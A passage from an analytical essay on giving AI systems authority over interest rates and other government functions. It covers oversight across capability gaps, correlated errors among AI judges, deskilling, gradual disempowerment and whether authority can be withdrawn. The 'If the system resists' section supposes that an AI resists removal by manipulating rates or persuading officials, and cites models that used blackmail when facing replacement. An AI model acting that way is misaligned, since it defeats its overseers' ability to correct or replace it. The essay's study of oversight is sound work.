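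The members didn't need to build their own model for this exchange. They questioned economists who knew such models well, and one member, Lord King, had been governor of the Bank. So overseers can make up for their own ignorance if they can find independent people about as skilled as the agent. This answers the claim that every overseer must understand the agent, but not Rost's main worry, because overseers would find no human witnesses who could match a superintelligent AI.

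The inquiry also suggests that human checks are less independent than he assumes. Raghuram Rajan, a former head of India's central bank, told the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee that economists learn the same view of the economy at university and bring it to central banks. Other central banks made the same mistake about inflation in 2021. By the same arithmetic, today's oversight of central banks is probably between 0.8% and 20% too. A large capability gap would make this weakness much worse.

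### Using AI to oversee AI

If no human is skilled enough to oversee the AI, Parliament could consult other AI systems. Rost sets this possibility aside by imagining a single AI, but he thinks any workable proposal would probably need several that checked one another. These checks would be less useful if the systems made the same mistakes.

How much a second checker helps depends on how many errors it shares with the first. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of two checkers that wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims. If their errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims get past both. If the weaker checker also makes all of the better one's errors, 5% do. Choosing models from different families barely helped in the paper's tests. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method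 of reading the models' internal states, and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, though independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When n judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth about

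n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent votes. Here r was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. Some of the "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with the human majority, since the questions included many on which people themselves were divided.

A panel equivalent to so few independent votes can still be useful. The 21 AI judges in *SynthAVE* (2026), which labelled products for online shops, were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel outperformed each judge alone. In Kohli's tests, by contrast, the best individual judge did about as well as the panel or better.

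The overseeing AI may also be weaker than the one it oversees, especially if Parliament trusts only older and simpler systems. Kim and colleagues' comparison of models' errors also found that models used as judges underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked correct answers wrong on questions they would have got wrong themselves. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) estimated how often weaker systems could successfully oversee stronger ones in four games. The gap was 400 Elo points, which in chess would give the stronger player about ten of every eleven points. Oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debate game, 13.5% in Mafia, a game of deception, and about 10% in the other two, one of which involved hidden flaws in computer code. The rates fell further as the gap grew.

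*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments in which judges were less accurate when they questioned one AI adviser than when two AIs argued for opposite answers. The single adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and often misled human judges by obscuring the relevant evidence. An MP who questions the AI that set the interest rate is in much the same position as those judges, and would probably do better with a second AI arguing for a different rate.

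### Answers that are hard to find but easy to check

A less capable overseer can sometimes verify an answer they could never have found. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that in July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with the company's model Fable 5. The conjecture says that a certain kind of polynomial map can always be reversed by another polynomial map. A mathematician can check a counterexample without knowing how the AI found it. They only have to calculate that the map is of the right kind and find two points that it sends to the same place, since such a map cannot be reversed. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified it with a computer proof checker in an entry dated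 the day of the announcement.

An overseer can test some claims even without the ability to judge them directly. For example, a colour-blind person might have a red ball and a green ball that look identical to them, and a friend who says the colours differ. The colour-blind person hides the balls, decides at random whether to swap them, and then asks the friend whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, the friend could only guess, and would be right ten times in a row less than once in 1,000 attempts. Because each choice is random and independent of the others, a more capable friend would guess no better. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* applies this idea to AI. A person accepts a model's answer only if it passes checks that each have a limited chance of letting a false claim through, however persuasive the model may be.

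This approach works poorly for interest rates. An overseer can check whether the AI used the latest data, did its arithmetic correctly and stayed within its legal powers. But whether the rate should be 4% depends on future events and on how much the country values jobs relative to stable prices, and the overseer cannot settle either with a quick calculation.

### Judging by results

Rost considers good results the strongest argument for giving an AI authority. Raz's account of legitimacy allows this in principle, because people who can assess an authority's record may rely on it even if they cannot reconstruct its reasoning.

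For some tasks, overseers can make such an assessment however large the capability gap. If an AI chooses which tax returns to audit, for example, the tax office could also audit 1,000 returns picked at random. If 30% of the AI's choices involved underpayment, compared with 5% of the random ones, the AI would clearly be good at finding it. The random audits would also reveal kinds of evasion that the AI was missing. The AI could not influence this comparison as long as humans picked the random returns and carried out the audits themselves.

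A central bank makes about eight interest rate decisions a year for a single economy, and inflation responds to each only after a year or two. Overseers of an AI that set rates could tell from the published inflation rate if it let prices run out of control, but it could take them decades to show that it had been causing slightly more unemployment than necessary.

Danaher objects that, even for tax audits, it is not enough for the system to usually pick the right people. He argues that treating citizens as equals means letting them examine and challenge the factors that led to a decision, though not every detail. Parliament can use random audits to check that the system works on average, but these don't explain to a particular taxpayer why the system chose him or her.

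### Is the conclusion built into the test?

Rost anticipates the objection that his argument is circular, because he takes his requirements from theories in which citizens are expected to understand and contest power, then applies them to an AI he has defined as beyond human understanding. He replies that existing institutions get varied results on his test, whereas they would all fail a rigged one. He also proposes asking, for each failure, whether the fault is in the AI or in the theory.

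The first reply is weak because a test can distinguish well among human institutions and still be certain to fail anything superhuman. His definition of a "radical" capability gap is also a problem. He places it at the point where overseers can no longer judge the agent well enough for the usual controls to work, which makes it true by definition that those controls fail when the gap is radical.

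His second reply is better because it makes the conclusion conditional. If overseers can no longer judge an AI independently, several controls that look separate will fail together. Whether they still can is a factual question, and the answer may differ between tasks. The same AI could be beyond effective oversight when it sets interest rates but easy to oversee when it selects tax returns or proves theorems.

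### Safeguards that do not depend on understanding

Central bankers also live under the rules they make, which would matter for oversight even if an AI were no more capable than they are. John Locke thought legislators had a reason to make laws for the public good because they would have to obey those laws once they went home. Similarly, a rate-setter pays the same prices as everybody else and may have a mortgage. An AI has no household, so it lacks this incentive, though the effect on rate-setters is probably modest because they are well paid and seldom at risk of losing their jobs in a recession.

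Officials also care what their community thinks of them. In emergencies, the Roman Senate could have a dictator appointed with sweeping powers for up to six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, is said to have won his war and resigned within sixteen days. Rost attributes the office's success partly to social ties, since a dictator who refused to step down would have faced the anger of people he had to live among. Rost also notes that emergency powers tended to expand and last when such ties weakened.

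These ties can also distort judgement. Central bank researchers seem to gain by reporting that their employer's policies work, and officials can have conflicts of interest. Charlotte Hogg, for example, lost her post over a conflict involving her brother, who worked at Barclays. A government could avoid such family conflicts by replacing human officials with an AI, but it would also lose the restraint that comes from caring what other people think.

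Human officials also need other people to carry out their decisions, and those people can refuse. Andrew Jackson had to dismiss a Treasury secretary before he could move the government's deposits out of the Second Bank of the United States. Fabo and colleagues note that two senior German officials, Axel Weber and Jürgen Stark, reportedly quit their ECB posts in protest at the bank's asset purchases. The public can see from a resignation like that that something may be wrong, even if few people could follow the economic dispute behind it.

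Parliament could keep some of this protection by requiring human staff to carry out an AI's decisions. The staff would be most useful against obvious errors. A Bank employee would question an instruction to raise the interest rate to 40%, but would have no reason to object to raising it to 4.25% when 4% would have been better.

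## Could authority given to an AI be withdrawn in practice?

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk and began removing its model, Claude, from military systems. The department had rejected Anthropic's demand for contract terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Claude was part of several systems by then, and removing it took about eight months, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (Qué!, 2026) reports that the department finished more than a month after its own deadline.

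Those responsible for the change said it went well, though they had an interest in saying so. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, as saying that users of Maven, an intelligence analysis platform, preferred newer versions of ChatGPT. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the technology chief of Palantir, which runs Maven, said the switch had no operational impact.

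Even so, this withdrawal was easy because rival companies could supply similar models, and people still made the decisions that Claude informed, so nobody had to relearn a job. If an AI system held all nine votes on the Bank of England's rate-setting committee, Parliament would need to find people who could set interest rates in its place.

### How leaving becomes too expensive

Parliament could repeal the system's authority in a day. Whether it could do so without serious disruption would depend on changes outside the statute, mostly made through a series of reasonable decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an institution's dependence on an AI process can keep it going even if the AI has no desire to preserve itself.

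One such change is the loss of skilled staff. If a team of 40 forecasters hires nobody and loses a tenth of its remaining members every year, about five will be left after twenty years, and they will have spent much of that time watching an AI do the forecasting.

Skill can also fade while the staff are still there. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4% of the time a few months afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall.

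*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how relying on AI can erode a person's skill. Skill grows through practice and decays when AI does the work, and the person relies on AI more whenever AI-assisted work seems to beat unaided work. Skill would settle at a single level if the amount of delegation were fixed in advance, but because reliance responds to results, it can settle at either a high level or a low one, depending on where the person starts. A more capable AI increases the range of starting points that lead to the low level. Performance can improve at first and still end up worse than it would have been without AI, so good early results are a poor guide to whether the skill will last.

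The model describes one learner, whereas an institution can hire replacements as long as other people still have the skills. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect people and firms to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon replace. If every central bank used an AI system, few students would train for forecasting jobs that no longer existed, and a government that wanted forecasters back would have to wait for universities to produce them.

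An AI system's authority would be harder to withdraw once other people had built on its decisions. Libor was a set of interest rates that banks calculated daily from their estimates of what it would cost them to borrow. Traders had manipulated it, and by 2017 hardly anyone defended it. That July Andrew Bailey, then head of Britain's financial conduct regulator, announced that his agency would stop compelling banks to support Libor after 2021. But contracts worth about $200 trillion relied on the dollar version alone, and the last Libor rates ended only in September 2024. Similarly, Greece's government judged leaving the euro unbearable in 2015 largely because so much else was in euros. If an AI system published a new forecast every hour, mortgage lenders, pension funds and the government's own debt managers would soon be running software that depended on it.

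Rivalry between states can make it harder to withdraw authority from an AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that countries relying on people for defence or economic planning may fall behind those that hand more to AI. Suppose two hostile states let AI systems direct their air defences, and the systems react in seconds where officers would need minutes. Both governments might prefer that both sides return to using officers, but neither would want to go first. A treaty could help only if each side could check what software the other was running. The pressure is much weaker for interest rates, because slightly worse monetary policy lowers a country's output but doesn't make it lose a war.

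A private supplier creates a different problem, because Parliament would no longer be the only body able to change or end the arrangement. The company might stop offering the model or update it, which could change the priorities that examiners had tested. DiMolfetta reports in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (2026) that parts of the US National Security Agency lost access to one of Anthropic's models in June 2026, during the company's dispute with the Pentagon. That September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk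 Designation Upheld* (2026).

That argument would apply at least as strongly to a company whose model set a country's interest rates. A government could insist on running its own copy of the model on its own computers, but it would then need engineers who could maintain the model without the company. A company that earned a lot from the contract would also have good reason to lobby against ending it.

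### How the remit grows

The system becomes harder to remove with each new task it is given. Rost describes three ways an AI's remit could expand, and central banks have experienced versions of all three.

An AI could accumulate authority lawfully, one grant at a time. Legislators see that it does its first job better than people did, so they give it another. Each grant has proper democratic authority, but together they leave elected bodies with little to decide. Parliament expanded the Bank of England's remit after the financial crisis, though it did so because the previous arrangements had failed rather than because the Bank had performed so well. Rost suggests constitutional rules that make further grants difficult. In Britain such rules would be weak, since one Parliament cannot bind the next.

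A crisis can produce the same result without prior permission. An AI might act outside its mandate during a financial collapse or a pandemic, and legislators might approve the action afterwards because it is hard to object to something that worked. The European Central Bank's 2012 promise to buy government bonds is a partial precedent. The bank always maintained that this was within its mandate, but judges settled the question only after the promise had calmed the markets. Rost proposes agreeing in advance on what the AI may do in an emergency, as Tucker does for central banks, but nobody can list every emergency.

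The last way an AI could widen its remit is through boundaries that were never clear. House building affects rents, and rents affect inflation, so a system responsible for inflation could make a reasonable case for a say in planning permission. Rost thinks an AI that is good at finding such connections would always have an incentive to widen its remit in the name of coordination. He would have an independent body rule on where the mandate ends. Such rulings can be hard even for legal experts, as when German and EU judges disagreed about whether the ECB's bond purchases were within its mandate.

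Rost points out that limiting the AI's expansion to tasks that people have shown they cannot do well would exclude almost nothing if the AI were better than people at nearly every task of government.

An AI can also gain power without any change to its remit. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI systems that list options for a manager, who then approves one.

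Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, finds the same pattern in imperial China. After a rebellion in the eighth century, the Tang emperors used palace eunuchs to carry military orders faster than the civil service could. These messengers gradually gained the authority to decide which reports the emperor saw first. According to an eleventh-century history that Niu quotes, their power came to exceed the chancellor's, though the emperor remained formally supreme.

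Niu also compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digitized administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI sectors. The data cannot show whether these countries had fewer failures or dealt with them internally before anyone outside noticed. If some failures were dealt with internally, voters in the best-run countries would have the least reason to reconsider what they had delegated.

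### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have been able to correct their institutions partly through elections and consumer choices, but perhaps even more because institutions depend on people. A state funded by taxes has a reason to keep its citizens educated and productive. It also needs soldiers and police, who can refuse an order, and officials, who use their own judgement when they apply a rule.

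If AI systems did most of this work, elections could continue while governments had less and less reason to respond to voters. This could happen without any AI seeking power, because competing companies and states would keep replacing people with AI that was cheaper and better. The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people may be prosperous and safe but have little influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle even to meet basic needs.

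The closest existing example is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such states tend to become less responsive to their citizens. *From Rents to Welfare*, however, shows that some oil-rich states provide generous welfare. In Oman and elsewhere, rulers did so because they feared revolt, when revolutionary movements threatened to win mass support. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance and policing to reduce that fear too.

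In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson disputes much of the argument that humanity could gradually lose power to AI. He writes that even if nobody earned wages, income would still go to the people who owned the companies and machines. He also finds it hard to see how the few dozen people running the leading states and AI companies would lose control of AI systems that did what they wanted. He expects power to become concentrated among a few people and thinks this is far more likely than everybody losing it. The difference may not comfort ordinary citizens much, since they wouldn't make the decisions in either case.

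One of the paper's authors replies in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that AI systems might serve each person faithfully and still fail to solve problems that require cooperation. In the author's example, several small states in an arms race each have an AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might find cleverer ways to threaten one another. The author is not certain which would happen, and says it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter.

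Davidson also thinks that a gradual process leaves time to respond, with AI to help. This is probably true of its early stages. However, Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that people would also be losing their ability to respond. In Sahoo's simulation, institutions that bypass human judgement lose the expertise to contest AI decisions, and below a certain level they can no longer rebuild it. Without safeguards, they reach that point in 15 to 20 years. Procedures for contesting decisions, and rules that direct attention to important problems, delay it to 25 to 35 years but do not prevent it. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts for any real government, but the underlying reasoning is sound, since an appeals procedure is of little use without people able to judge the appeals.

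The change may begin less dramatically. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will compete with human–AI teams before they compete with independent AI systems. If teams whose human members seldom question the AI outperform people working alone, important work could gradually reflect less of what people value, even while it is still credited to people.

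An AI central bank would not bring about this outcome by itself, because the state would still depend on people's work and taxes. The argument is about the combined effect of many such grants of authority.

### What the safeguards cost

In its constitution for Claude (2026), which sets out the values and conduct it wants from its models, Anthropic says it expects to let AI systems act independently in more situations as trust in them grows. But it considers granting them high-stakes power that could become effectively irrevocable a much bigger step. It says this step calls for extreme caution, and it wants to avoid taking it for now wherever possible. It also warns that people might do so unwisely or by accident.

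This is one company's position and binds no government, but its warning about accidents seems well founded. Parliament would be unlikely to grant an AI irrevocable authority. It would more likely grant revocable authority and then, some years later, stop funding the alternatives, which could make the authority hard to withdraw.

A narrow mandate leaves Parliament less to take back, but it also prevents the AI from doing some good in related areas. For example, a system that sets interest rates but may not see the accounts of individual banks could miss the start of a banking crisis. Narrow mandates can also widen, as the Bank of England's did. Even a narrow power such as setting interest rates can be hard to take back, because the whole economy adjusts to those rates.

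An expiry date makes the legislature decide again, and American history shows that this can end an institution's authority. Congress let the First Bank of the United States expire in 1811, when the vice president's casting vote defeated renewal in the Senate. Five years later, after struggling to pay for a war, Congress created the Second Bank, which also expired. The drawback is that nobody can rely on a promise of low inflation beyond the expiry date. Renewal can also become a habit. Under American law a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 every year for more than four decades. If Parliament had no other way to set interest rates, its vote on renewing the AI's authority would be equally routine.

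If the AI's authority has an expiry date, people must be ready to take over. Parliament could keep a committee of nine economists who publish their own preferred interest rate before seeing the AI's. Their salaries would be a trivial expense for a government. It would be harder to attract good people to a job in which their decisions never counted, and to stop them from guessing the AI's rate. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) argues that newcomers need hard cases to develop judgement, which suggests that the committee should sometimes set the actual rate.

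To take back control from an AI, a human committee would only need to set interest rates about as well as people did before the AI took over, which the country managed to live with. But the committee could not keep up with an AI that improved every year, so going back would seem like a bigger loss each year, even if the committee remained just as good.

Using several suppliers protects against the failure or misconduct of one company. Michael, the Pentagon official, told Vincent that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. But a government would have to test and maintain every model and decide what to do when they disagreed. If the models shared a blind spot, switching between them would not remove it. And because the government could easily replace one AI with another, it might see even less reason to keep people who could do the work.

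The most direct test is to suspend the system on purpose. The human committee could set the rate at one of the eight meetings each year, which would show whether the staff, data and legal powers were still in working order. Governments have almost no practice at this, since Britain, Canada and Australia have never used their overrides. The US Naval Academy, by contrast, has prepared for the loss of a technology. In 2015 it resumed teaching navigation by the stars because satellite navigation might fail or come under attack.

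A rehearsal, in which the committee decides without the AI for one meeting, makes decisions slightly worse. It also leaves out the hardest part of a real withdrawal, which is that investors might panic. In a rehearsal they would have no reason to, because they would know that the AI was coming back at the next meeting and could reverse whatever the committee had done.

These safeguards differ in how much they weaken the commitment that insulation is supposed to provide. An expiry date weakens it directly. Spare suppliers and a trained committee leave the law as hard to change as before, but ensure that the country could cope if it were repealed. They are therefore better suited to a delegation meant to solve a commitment problem.

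### If the system resists

All these measures would work only if the AI let people remove it. After President Jackson vetoed the Second Bank's new charter and moved the government's deposits elsewhere, the Bank's president, Nicholas Biddle, cut back its lending, partly hoping that hardship would change politicians' minds. An AI that wanted to keep its position could similarly raise interest rates before a vote on renewal and give a plausible economic reason. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, models facing replacement used whatever leverage they had, although the researchers had left them few other options.

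Anthropic's constitution asks Claude not to undermine legitimate efforts to correct it or shut it down, though it may object. But developers cannot yet be sure that training produces the behavior they ask for. Rost therefore wants identifiable human institutions to have the power to overrule or dissolve an AI authority, and wants the use of that power to require no abilities they lack, such as the ability to outwit the AI.

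The simplest protection is to limit what the AI can reach. If it only produced a number for human staff to put into effect, the staff could stop acting on that number. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that such restrictions can reduce the harm from a failure without changing the model, but that a system can still have effects through people who rely on what it tells them. An AI with no access to the payment system could still persuade a chancellor that removing the AI would cause a crash. Without a human forecast to compare with the AI's, the chancellor would have no good way to tell a threat from honest advice.

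### Is a grant that cannot be taken back disempowerment?

Suppose voters freely gave an AI system authority over interest rates, and it has set them well for decades without harming anyone. If removing it would now do more harm than any government would accept, its authority cannot be withdrawn in practice.

One answer is that the people have still been disempowered, because they can no longer correct these decisions, however good they are. Dahl would have said that they had alienated the power, not delegated it. Relative disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, is compatible with rising incomes and excellent public services. And citizens who were children when Parliament granted the authority never agreed to it.

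Davidson, by contrast, thinks that handing decisions to an AI that truly shared people's aims could give people more effective control over their situation, because humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. A country that reliably gets the inflation rate it wants has, in one sense, more control over prices than one whose officials keep missing the target. Davidson adds that not handing control to such an AI could be a grave mistake.

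The two answers rely on different meanings of control. Davidson means getting the results one wants, while Dahl includes being able to choose differently. The difference matters when people change their minds. A later generation might prefer 3% inflation to 2%. If Parliament can still change the target and the system follows it, people can still direct the system but can no longer manage without it, which is a serious but partial loss. If the system keeps to the old target, or if nobody can tell whether it has really adopted the new one, they can no longer direct it either. Davidson's answer holds only while the AI continues to share people's aims, and a country that has let its own experts go has few ways to find out whether it does.
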